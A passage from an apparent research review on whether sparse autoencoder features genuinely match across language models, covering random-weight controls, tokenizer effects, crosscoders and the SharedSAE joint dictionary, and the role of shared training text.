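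Random parts did much worse in another study. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests whether SAE latents help match entries in collections such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics. A random encoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity scored below the model's ordinary activations on every task, so what the encoder had learned evidently mattered for this matching.

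Neither experiment shows how well features from untrained language models would match. Korznikov and colleagues did find that SAEs with random parts can produce latents with convincing descriptions, which weakens the common argument that a match is real because both latents have such descriptions.

### A trained Pythia against a randomised one

Lan and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether text alone can explain the feature matches they found. They trained one set of SAEs on Pythia-70m and another on a copy with randomised weights. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, allowed 32 to be active per token, and trained on 100 million tokens. The SAEs reconstructed the two networks' activations about equally well, explaining on average 75% of the variance for the trained network and 71% for the randomised one.

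The researchers then matched the latents on 40,000 tokens and applied their usual filters. Only about 1% of pairs passed, and these had very low SVCCA and RSA scores, even between corresponding layers. Lan and colleagues conclude that their method detects structure in the model's computation and not just the sparsity of text. The result counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that most latents in both networks detect the same ordinary words. If they did, many pairs should have passed the filters, which require the two latents to share a token among their five strongest.

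Three features of the control limit what it can establish.

Lan and colleagues randomised Pythia's other weights but kept its trained embeddings. This should have made the two networks more alike, which makes the low scores more surprising. But it also means that the randomised copy was still partly trained, and any remaining similarity could come from the embeddings.

**The SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained themselves matched poorly even on trained models.** They kept only 2–4% of pairs on average in comparisons between trained models, which Lan and colleagues attribute to shorter training. EleutherAI's SAEs, which were trained on about 8 billion tokens, typically kept 20–30%. The 1% figure should therefore be compared with 2–4%, not 20–30%. The SVCCA scores should also be compared with a lower benchmark, because two sets of Lan and colleagues' SAEs, trained from different seeds on the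 same trained Pythia, averaged only 0.376 for corresponding layers.

**Only one of the networks was untrained.** A trained network can differ greatly from an untrained one even if two untrained networks are very similar. Suppose a trained network has separate latents for "small" in phrases about businesses, children and amounts, while an untrained network has one general "small" latent. If each separate latent covers a third of the general latent's squared activation, it would correlate with the general latent at only about $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58. The general latents in two untrained networks could still correlate at nearly 1.

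### The comparison that would settle it

The decisive null baseline would match features between two untrained networks, using the same text, tokenizer and SAE recipe as for a trained pair. Nobody appears to have published this test. Existing baselines don't show what two SAEs would learn from two networks with random weights. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs, and Wang and colleagues used a random SAE. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that Gurnee and colleagues randomly rotated the neurons of a trained model.

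The test would be fairly easy to run on Pythia because the initial weights are public. Researchers could take two sizes of the model, check that their embeddings were independently random, and train SAEs on each for as long as it takes to get consistent matches between trained models. They should also try random weights with the same scale as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on networks with these rescaled weights resembled SAEs on trained networks more closely than SAEs on the initial weights did.

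To compare trained and untrained networks, researchers would need to compare latents with similar frequency and entropy, and report how many of each kind there were, because average correlations alone could be misleading. Suppose 40% of the latents in a pair of trained models detect single tokens and match with a correlation of 0.95, while the rest match at 0.50. The average is 0.68. In an untrained pair, 90% might detect single tokens and match at 0.95, while the rest match at 0.10. That average is about 0.87, higher than for the trained pair, even though the trained models share many complex latents and the untrained ones share almost none.

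If untrained networks matched equally well within each group, activity correlations would provide no evidence of convergence. If they matched well only on single-token latents, researchers could set those aside and study the rest.

### Which matches text alone could explain

This rival explanation most easily accounts for latents for single words, word fragments and punctuation marks. These latents also produce most of the correlations near 1 that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba. They may still accurately reflect what the models represent, since any language model has to keep track of the current token. But if untrained networks also represent the current token, matching latents for it are not evidence that training made the models converge.

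Some latents for broad contexts might also arise without training. An untrained transformer still mixes information from earlier tokens into each activation, so a passage full of brackets and semicolons would affect the activations for every token in it. Bricken and colleagues found that some latents in their shuffled network responded to parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, though they couldn't make sense of the pattern.

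Latents that respond to many words with related meanings are much harder to explain. In an untrained network, the embeddings for "growth" and "development" are no more similar than those for any other two words, so nothing in them would lead an SAE to assign both words to one latent. Similar contexts could make the two words' representations slightly more similar, but probably not enough to produce a clear latent for economic progress.

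Researchers may have to look for such latents deliberately, because Ognev and colleagues note that browsing the strongest activations mostly turns up common words. They instead started with 13 families of concepts and tested latents on matched pairs of texts. A latent had to respond in all four models, and its strongest activations in other text had to fit the concept. Most candidates failed, but one that passed responded to the same kind of value judgement in two languages, which token identity can't easily explain. However, the latent came from a joint dictionary, whose training had encouraged agreement between the models.

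The rival explanation also does not easily account for similar arrangements of latents. Random embeddings would place "king" and "queen" in unrelated directions in each network, so two untrained networks should have low SVCCA and RSA scores even if their latents were active on exactly the same tokens. The scores that Lan and colleagues found between trained models therefore probably reflect something the models learned, though that could just be which words tend to occur together in their training text.

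## Do matches hold between models with different tokenizers?

The main post-hoc studies compared only models that share a tokenizer, so some of their matches may come from the shared list of tokens. Researchers have since developed ways to compare models with different tokenizers, and matches between separately trained SAEs persist but are weaker. Training one dictionary on several models at once produces much closer agreement, though the joint training itself causes part of that agreement.

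### How a shared tokenizer can create matches

Tokenizers often split words into pieces that mean nothing alone, such as the "lat" in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. If two models share a tokenizer that produces this piece, both of their SAEs can learn a latent for it. A third model's tokenizer might instead split the same words into "super", "lative" and "ness", and into "Dov" and "latov". That model would never receive "lat" as a unit, so the latent would have no obvious match there. The match between the first two models would reflect their shared token vocabulary rather than anything about the world.

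In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) show how much tokenizers can affect agreement between models. They corrupted the input of nine models that turn sentences into vectors, and measured how quickly performance fell as the corruption increased. The fitted decay rates were nearly the same for all nine models (1.41 to 1.57) when they deleted random words, but ranged from 5.68 to 8.70 when they replaced random characters.

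Their explanation is that deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the other tokens unchanged, while changing one character makes the tokenizer split the whole word differently. With 10% of characters or words corrupted, each changed character altered about three tokens, and each deleted word altered between 1.0 and 1.7. Under character noise, the models' performance curves differed by 14.2% on average, but by only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that shared a tokenizer.

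Models that share a tokenizer are often related in other ways, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole reduction. But a further test by Tao and colleagues supports a role for the tokenizer. They kept the number of corrupted characters constant but grouped them into longer and longer blocks, which disturbed fewer tokens, and the difference between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

The study measured model outputs rather than SAE latents, but it suggests that changing the tokenizer would mainly break matches between latents for spellings and word fragments, and would have less effect on matches between latents for whole words and themes.

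### Lining up text that two models cut differently

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve the alignment problem by matching stretches of text instead of tokens. Suppose two models cut the sentence "It seemed unbelievable in 1989" as follows:

| Text in the window | Model A's tokens | Model B's tokens | Activations compared |
|---|---|---|---|
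| It | It | It | "It" and "It" |
| seemed | seemed | seemed | "seemed" and "seemed" |
| unbeliev | un, believ | unbel, iev | "believ" and "iev" |
| able | able | able | "able" and "able" |
| in | in | in | "in" and "in" |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 | "1989" and "9" |

The procedure first compares the next token from each model. If the two tokens contain the same text, their activations form a pair. If they don't, the procedure adds a token to whichever side has the shorter text, and repeats this until both sides match. In the third window, model A has "un" and model B has "unbel". Model A's side is shorter, so the procedure extends it to "unbeliev". Model B's side is now shorter, and adding "iev" makes the two equal.

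The comparison uses only the activation at the end of each window, because by then both models have processed all of the window's text. At "198", model B has not yet processed the final 9.

The method rarely fails on English text. Ognev and colleagues extended it to four models at once and fully aligned all but nine of 11,504 passages. Seven of the failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two involved 17-digit codes.

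However, the repair is a weaker test of the tokenizer explanation than it looks. In 93% of Ognev and colleagues' windows, every model had one token. The four tokenizers therefore split most English text in the same way, and a latent for a common word such as "free" can match latents in other models partly because each tokenizer keeps the word whole. The procedure also discards the activations inside longer windows, which make up about 5–7% of each model's tokens and come from the places where tokenizers disagree, so a latent that was active only on "198" would be left out of the comparison.

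Ognev and colleagues found that agreement varied only slightly with a token's frequency, the kind of content it came from and its position in the text. Running the same check on the 7% of windows that the tokenizers split differently would test the tokenizer explanation directly.

### Matching separate SAEs across four tokenizers

Post-hoc matching doesn't need a shared tokenizer when windows are aligned. Ognev and colleagues compared their own method with this approach. They trained a separate SAE on each of four models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba), Llama-3.2-1B (Meta), OLMo-2-1B (Allen Institute for AI) and Gemma-3-1B (Google). The median correlation between a latent and its best partner in another model was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. For two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, the median was 0.77.

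A median correlation of 0.45 is unlikely to be due to chance. The average latent was active at about 390 of the 100,000 sampled positions. Even for a latent active at only 10 positions, the minimum allowed, the best match found by chance would typically have a correlation of about 0.1.

The models in this comparison are more independent of each other than Pythia and Mamba or the two sizes of Gemma, because their developers, tokenizers and training sets all differ, even if the training sets overlap. The matches are also weaker. The score across models is 58% of the score within one model (0.45/0.77), compared with 84% for Pythia and Mamba (0.681/0.806).

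The tokenizers may explain only part of this drop, because Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba for the best match, whereas Ognev and colleagues compared a single layer, about 85% of the way through each network. Researchers could isolate the tokenizer's effect by training two copies of a model on the same text with different tokenizers.

A partner with a modest correlation can still track related content. For each of ten categories of content, Ognev and colleagues took the five latents in each SAE that best detected the category and tested their partners in the other models. On average, the partners were 97% as good at detecting it. But the original latents were themselves poor detectors, with average precision between 0.15 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

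### Training one dictionary on several models

A joint dictionary removes the need to pair latents at all. The best-known design is the crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024. It has a single list of latents but a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs to get one strength for each latent, and each decoder uses these strengths to rebuild its own model's activation. Latent $i$ therefore has one decoder direction in model A, $d_i^A$, and another in model B, $d_i^B$. Comparing their lengths indicates which model the latent serves:

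$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes to both models, and a value near 1 or 0 means it contributes almost entirely to A or B, respectively.

Crosscoders favour shared latents because one active latent can reduce the error in both models, and they can even merge different features. Suppose model A has a feature for dogs and model B has one for fur. Each is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and 80 of those tokens are the same. Two separate latents would reconstruct both features perfectly but need 200 activations. A single latent active on the dog tokens needs only 100, but it wrongly adds fur on 20 tokens and misses it on another 20, for a total squared error of 40. If the 100 spare activations can remove more than 40 units of error elsewhere, the merged latent gives the lower loss. A researcher would then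 see one shared latent even though the models have two different features.

In 2025, Thasarathan and colleagues built a universal SAE for three vision models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder sets the strengths of the latents, and each model's decoder must rebuild that model's activations from those latents. SPARC, published by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues in 2026, adds up each latent's strengths across all the encoders and keeps the latents with the largest totals. It also trains each decoder to rebuild its model's activation from another model's latents.

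### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models with different tokenizers in a method called SharedSAE. They trained it on the four models above, using 4 million aligned positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational quality. It had 32,768 latents, of which 128 could be active at each position.

Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which turns its activation $x_m$ into a list of strengths $a_m$. In half of the training steps, the SAE selects one set of latents for all four models:

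$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right)$$

Dividing each list by its length keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the selection. Suppose two models give three latents the strengths (300, 400, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), and only one latent can be active. Adding the raw numbers gives (300.8, 400, 0.6), so the SAE picks the second latent based almost entirely on the first model's activations. The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), which add up to (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), so the SAE picks the first latent, which is strong in both. The typical activations of these four models differ in length by a factor of about a thousand, and in a version without this scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

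In the other half of the training steps, the SAE selects latents by their strengths in one randomly chosen model and uses those latents for all four models. This trains it to work when only one model is available.

The main part of the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m} E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'})$$

where $E$ is the squared error divided by the squared length of the activation. The first sum is the ordinary SAE objective for each model. In the second, $\hat{x}_{m \to m'}$ is the copy of model $m'$'s activation that its decoder makes from model $m$'s strengths, after rescaling. This sum covers all 12 ordered pairs of models, and it is small only if a latent's strength in one model is a good guide to its strength in the others.

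### What SharedSAE found

Ognev and colleagues tested the dictionary on held-out text, both with a joint selection of latents and with latents selected from one model's activations at a time. They also trained SPARC and a universal SAE on the same data:

| Method | Variance explained, one model at a time | Median correlation, joint selection | Median correlation, separate selection |
|---|---|---|---|
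| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 83.1% | not applicable | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 76.0% | not applicable | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance, 96.6% as much as separate SAEs did (83.1%). When latents were selected separately, its correlations were 1.8 times as high as those of post-hoc matches. At a typical position, the four separate selections of 128 latents had 59 in common, compared with about 3 by chance.

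The other methods did better than the zeros in the last column suggest. SPARC's four selections still had 49 latents in common at a typical position. But its selections from Gemma's activations used only about 7,700 different latents, while those from OLMo's used about 31,000. Most of the latents in the median were rare ones on which the selections from the other three models didn't match.

SharedSAE's results also weaken the idea that latents match mainly because they detect the same token. Only 1.3–1.7% of its latents were single-token detectors. Among the 50 positions where a typical latent activated most strongly, the most common token accounted for 12%. These figures come from a late layer, where latents tend to respond to a wider range of tokens, so detecting the same token could still explain matches in early layers.

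### How much of the agreement does the training impose?

Selecting latents separately removes one artificial source of agreement. Under joint selection, a latent is active at the same positions in all the models by design, which raises its correlation regardless of what the models represent. The fall from 0.90 to 0.79 roughly indicates the size of this effect. But separate selection happens after training, and by then the encoders have already learned to give the same latents similar strengths in every model.

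Suppose researchers trained a classifier on each model's activations to detect words that start with Q. The classifiers would probably agree on nearly every token. Their agreement would show that each model's activations contain enough information to identify these words, but not that any of the models has a feature for them. SharedSAE's encoders have more freedom than these classifiers because they aren't trained to detect a property chosen in advance, but the loss still rewards them for finding latents that every model's activations can predict.

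Ognev and colleagues measured part of the effect by training a version without the second sum in the loss. In this earlier and smaller experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of top-50 positions the models had in common fell from 20 to 10. Some pressure to match remained even in this version, because the models still shared their selections during training.

Reconstruction hardly changed: it was 94.3% of the separate SAEs' level without the extra sum and 94.5% with it. Dictionaries with quite different levels of agreement can therefore describe the same activations about equally well. High agreement in a joint dictionary is evidence that a shared description of the models is possible, but not that the models use it.

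Testing a model that was not used to train the dictionary comes closer to showing whether matches come from the models or from the joint training. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze the dictionary, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The dictionary could not have adapted to the fourth model, yet on average it explained 97.9% as much of that model's variance as a separate SAE did. The median correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as when SharedSAE was trained on all four together. The frozen dictionary also worked without loss of accuracy for a later model from another company, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B.

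The new encoder still learned from the original models' selections, so training produced part of this agreement too. In a stricter control, the researchers fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen3's and passed the results through Qwen3's existing encoder, which had never received Gemma's activations. Gemma's latent strengths still correlated at 0.722 with those of the other original models. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a linear correspondence between the models' activation spaces, which the joint loss did not create. Fitting the same kind of map between untrained networks would show how much of that correspondence comes from the text alone.

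Ognev and colleagues also repeated their measurements on Wikipedia, which SharedSAE had not trained on, and found a median correlation of 0.72. They conclude that the agreement is a property of the models and not of the shared training text. The result shows that the dictionary isn't tied to FineWeb-Edu. But the test changed only the text passed through the SAE, not the text the language models learned from. All four models had very likely seen Wikipedia during training, so the test can't rule out shared pretraining data as the source of the common features.

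### Do the shared latents have the same meaning and effects?

To compare meaning across four models, the researchers described each of 90 latents separately for each model, using that model's strongest activations. All four descriptions were of the same concept for 88 of the 90 latents (98%). Of the 90, 24 concerned words, 51 phrases or grammar, and 15 abstract topics or styles of discourse. But most of the candidate latents had been selected partly because their activation strengths correlated well across models, so the 98% is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

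A second test used 100 latents sampled by how often they were active. Automatic descriptions based on all four models passed a strict clarity test in only 10.6% of cases, though separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%. Descriptions that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four. Clear descriptions therefore usually transfer between models, but most latents don't have one.

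To compare effects, the researchers added a latent's decoder direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 words or word pieces whose scores rose most. For 280 candidate latents, the median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. The true overlap in meaning is probably higher, because the comparison counted translations as different words. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

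They also tried to steer the models' writing with 12 of the latents. Steering at a moderate strength raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 30–42 percentage points, but made the writing less coherent. Random latents changed the share by no more than 4 points. Latents for topics such as religion and war generally worked, but those for month names and citation years never did, so a latent can evidently detect the same thing in every model without being able to make the models write it.

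Ognev and colleagues describe the overall agreement in effects as partial. They used English text and models with only about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Three SharedSAE runs from different seeds were almost equally accurate, but Paulo and Belrose found with ordinary SAEs that runs can be equally accurate without learning the same latents.

### Counting latents that belong to one model

Joint dictionaries would show how far models have converged if they could measure how many features belong to only one model. The two main studies give very different counts, largely because they define and look for these features differently.

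Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to find differences between models, so they changed the crosscoder to counter its preference for shared latents. They reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents for each model and prevented these latents from contributing to the other model. This fixed the split before training at 6,554 exclusive latents per model and about 118,000 shared ones. They also tried reserving 1% and 3%. Because the researchers chose these percentages, the 90% of latents that were shared does not measure how similar the models are.

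The data give little reason to prefer one setting. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a standard crosscoder and the version with reserved latents both explained 81.7% of the variance, and most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. One exception was a Qwen latent for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen's answers resemble propaganda but had almost no effect on Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may still represent the concept, since they claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction.

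Ognev and colleagues reserved no latents and found very few that were exclusive to one model. Of SharedSAE's 32,768 latents, 1,144 at first seemed exclusive because the SAE regularly selected them for only one model's activations. Most of these still had similar strengths in the other models. The researchers looked more closely at 66 that did not, and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model. For 21 of those, that model was Gemma.

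This doesn't mean that 99.93% of the models' features are shared. The training did little to encourage latents for features that helped only one model, and SharedSAE left about 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, which could include features specific to one model.

### Which models can share a space?

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained small adapters that translate four models' activations into a common 3,072-dimensional space, then trained one ordinary SAE in that space. To handle the different tokenizers, they used only positions where all the tokenizers had a token boundary.

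The SAE allowed 32 active latents. When any two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of the 32 (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either, was about 0.6). OLMo-2-7B, which was added after the SAE had been trained, matched the others just as well.

The adapters' loss rewarded agreement between models by pulling their activations for the same text together, though the SAE's own loss did not. When two models' activations are close in the common space, one SAE will give them many of the same latents. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the adapters work than that the models have the same features.

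Kim and colleagues chose their models by fitting a linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, then testing whether they could use the mapped activation for a passage to pick out the same passage from 4,096 options. This worked at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates. It worked at most 4.7% of the time for the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which they excluded. The candidates split the same way when Qwen3 replaced Llama as the reference.

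These failures might mean that the five models represent text very differently, or they could have a technical cause. A few very large activations can ruin a linear map, and Ognev and colleagues had to correct for differences in scale or outliers, as did Jiralerspong and Bricken. SharedSAE worked well with a smaller Gemma-3 model once that model's activations no longer dominated the selection. Until someone tries similar corrections on the five excluded models, the overlap of 0.6 applies only to models that had already passed a test of similarity.

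## Do matches reflect the world or shared training text?

Two models trained on the same text can have matching features because of that text, including its errors and habits. Editors of ancient works use the same logic to trace manuscripts. If two copies contain the same odd mistake, the scribes probably worked from a common source, because independent scribes rarely make the same mistake. An editor learns much less about where the copies came from when both have the correct wording. For language models, the common source is the training data, so matched features may reflect false claims in that data as well as true ones.

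### Models often make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, and the models agreed more often than that. Models from the same company agreed about 2 to 7 percentage points more often, and more accurate models also agreed more. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this agreement, since two accurate models would both choose the true answer and be marked wrong.

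*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper's first explanation is overlapping training data. But these correlations would be high even for unrelated forecasters, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick numbers around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each error and the forecaster's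 own guess adds 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

The multiple-choice results are better evidence of a common source, but models with no training text in common could also pick the same wrong option because it is tempting. All three studies concern answers rather than features.

### What the matched models have read

The models in the main matching studies could have learned the same features from the same documents. Pythia, Mamba and RWKV were all trained on the Pile, and Lan and colleagues compared only closely related models, such as two sizes of Gemma-2.

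For most open models, outsiders can't measure how much training text the models share, because developers release the weights but not the text. Pythia and OLMo are exceptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names the datasets behind dozens of chemistry and biology models, but lists only "Internet" for the language models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the language models it studies, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, draw on overlapping collections of web pages, computer code, books and Wikipedia. It describes complete independence as unattainable for models of this size.

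Choosing models from different developers reduces the overlap in their training text by an unknown amount. Ognev and colleagues' four models are the best case so far, but their test on Wikipedia did not vary the models' training text.

### Text statistics shape predictions

Models can also learn the same things from different documents if those documents have similar statistics. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 snapshots of language models at different points in training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked how well three simple quantities predict the probability a model gives to a word:

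$$\log p(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 S$$

Here $F$ is the logarithm of the word's frequency, $G$ is the logarithm of its probability given the previous four words, estimated from counts in a large corpus, and $S$ is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. None of the test sentences appeared in the models' training data, which the researchers could check because both training corpora are public.

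The formula fit the models' predictions best early in training, when the models relied mostly on word frequency. At that peak, it explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell, most for the largest models, but after the first training steps it never dropped below 50%.

The researchers also trained 18 small models, six for each of three architectures: Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. All three architectures received the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more, even between different architectures.

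Word statistics from the Pile predicted models trained on OpenWebText almost as well as word statistics from OpenWebText did. The two corpora are not independent, because the Pile includes a successor to OpenWebText. Still, the result suggests that removing duplicate documents would not make two English corpora independent, since they would still have much the same word frequencies and common phrases.

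### Similar predictions don't require the same features

Michaelov and colleagues measured behaviour, and two models can behave identically with different features inside. Suppose the best score for a word is $3f + g$, where $f$ depends on its frequency and $g$ on its fit with the context, and the two vary independently and by equal amounts. Model A has one feature for $f$ and one for $g$, with weights of 3 and 1. Model B has the features $u = f + g$ and $v = f - g$, with weights of 2 and 1. The scores are the same for every word:

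$$2u + v = 2(f + g) + (f - g) = 3f + g$$

Models A and B make identical predictions because both fit the same text, yet no feature in A correlates with any feature in B more strongly than 0.71.

The three quantities in the formula may also carry information about the world. "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" because the statement is true. In the larger models, the formula leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the more interesting features may have their effect there. The study therefore establishes that text statistics are a powerful common cause of similar predictions, but it can't establish how many matched latents they account for.

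### When the training data differ

Wang and colleagues compared models with different architectures trained on the same text, and the matches weakened only slightly. An experiment that varies the text while keeping the architecture constant is still missing.

Edamadaka and colleagues come close to this in another field. They compared 59 entries, mostly models of molecules, materials and proteins, but also a random baseline and three language models with three prompts each. Their main score, introduced by Huh and colleagues, compares each input's nearest neighbours between models.

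On materials similar to those in the training data, the dataset affected how similar the models' representations were more than the architecture did. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model both trained on the OMat24 dataset agreed more closely than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. On unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture instead. Most of them also performed poorly on these molecules while representing nearly identical information, so high similarity can come from a shared failure to learn what matters.

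The researchers conclude that scientific models are converging on a common representation of physical reality, but they also describe current materials models as limited by their data. Those data are also partly a human product, because the energies in the main materials datasets come from approximate quantum calculations rather than measurements. Models trained on them can therefore share the approximation's errors.

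SAE studies usually test models on ordinary English, which is similar to text they were all trained on. If language models behave like the materials models, changing the training text should reduce matches more than changing the architecture does. However, Shang and colleagues report that the choice of dataset had little effect on similarity between vision models with the same training objective, so the materials result may not apply to language models.

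### Models that learned different languages

In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose a more direct test. They would train an SAE on each of the Goldfish models, small language models that share a design and were each trained on a comparable amount of text in a single language. They would then pass translations of the same sentences through the models and pair latents one to one by how their activity correlates across sentences. A feature would count as universal if it had counterparts in at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages, depending on the threshold.

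Zhou and Salhan's proposal contains no results, and it has two weaknesses that a full study would need to fix. First, one baseline shuffles the order of the second model's latents before matching, but the matching algorithm ignores their order and would return the same score. The useful baseline shuffles the sentences so that translations no longer line up. Second, Zhou and Salhan expect the universal features to include punctuation, numerals and delimiters. Those matches would be the least informative, because they reflect writing conventions that many languages share.

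*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up with results, but it compares whole activations, not SAE latents. The researchers tested Goldfish models in nine languages using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity score. Translated sentences scored 0.78 on average across the 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences. Five larger single-language models from different research groups scored 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

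Part of this gap could come from superficial properties that translation tends to preserve, such as a sentence's length or the numbers in it. But the researchers also fitted a single rotation from one model's activation space to another's and used it to find the translation of each test sentence. They identified the correct translation out of about a thousand 88.7% of the time, which sentence length alone could not explain.

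The rotation also transferred facts between models. The researchers took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model as it completed a sentence about a different country's capital. This made the inserted country's capital more likely in 85% of cases, compared with about half for random vectors and 98% for the German model's own activations. The paper describes the result as flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any rise in the answer's probability.

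Shared documents are unlikely to explain these matches, because at most 0.1% of the 5,000 lines checked in each non-English corpus were in English. The corpora are still not fully independent in content, because translated news, encyclopedia articles and popular myths circulate in many languages.

The results also suggest that language itself affects the scores. English and German scored 0.82, but Chinese and Arabic only 0.64, and the strongest predictor of a pair's score was how much the two grammars differed (a rank correlation of −0.64). All nine languages describe the same world, so if its structure were the only thing the models had in common, grammar should not matter. But speakers of related languages also tend to live near each other and write about similar things, and the study does not separate these influences.

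### How the world could get in through text

The best reply from those who argue for convergence is that matches can reflect both shared text and the world. People write about the world, so its structure leaves patterns in their words, and a model that learns those patterns learns something about the world.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this could work for the months, which language models tend to arrange in a circle. Suppose people use each word $i$ most often at some time of year $t_i$, so that its frequency at time $t$ is

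$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t - t_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is positive near the word's peak season and negative far from it. Averaging over the year gives the probability that two words occur together:

$$P(i, j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big]$$

The function $K$ depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. For example, if $g$ is a wave that rises to 0.8 and falls to −0.8 once a year, two words that peak together, such as "ski" and "January", occur together 32% more often than chance. Words that peak six months apart occur together 32% less often than chance, and words that peak three months apart occur together at the chance rate. The logarithm of $1 + K$ is the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' argument. When it depends only on distance around a repeating cycle, the main directions of variation are a sine and a cosine wave, which together trace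 a circle.

The researchers then removed all counts of months occurring together in Wikipedia. Word vectors learned from the remaining statistics still placed the months, except "May", which has other meanings, in a circle in the correct order. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but a set of number words was not. The order evidently came from seasonal patterns in words across the whole vocabulary, not from lists of months. The theory could also explain the high RSA score that Lan and colleagues found for month names. The two Pythia models may arrange the months similarly because their text reflects the same seasons.

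The same process would also work for patterns that exist only in writing. If horoscopes often put "Aries" near "impulsive" and "Taurus" near "stubborn", two models could learn the same links between star signs and personality traits, even though people's personalities don't follow those links.

Three latents show how far the reply goes. Suppose two models trained on the same web pages each have:

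- a latent for the fact that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain
- a latent for the myth that people use only 10% of their brains
- a latent for the "[edit]" link that follows headings on copied Wikipedia pages

All three latents would match almost perfectly, and the formatting latent would probably match best, because it responds to one fixed string. Defenders of convergence could answer that myths and web pages are part of the world too. That answer is enough for Landau and Keren's modest reading, which concerns whatever generates the data, but not for their strong reading, which concerns reality itself, because the brain myth is false. A high match rate between models trained on the same text therefore can't show how much of what they share is true.

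### Do models agree about events or about words?

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined which properties of a sentence support agreement between models. They compared how one model arranged ordinary sentences with how another arranged altered versions of them. Changing the logical scope, for example from "not every guest left" to "every guest did not leave", reduced agreement much more than changing who did what to whom.

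"The nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" use the same words to describe different events. Swapping the roles this way affected the agreement between models less than we would expect if that agreement were mainly about events. This suggests that much of the agreement concerns topics and words, although Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over each sentence, which could hide finer distinctions.

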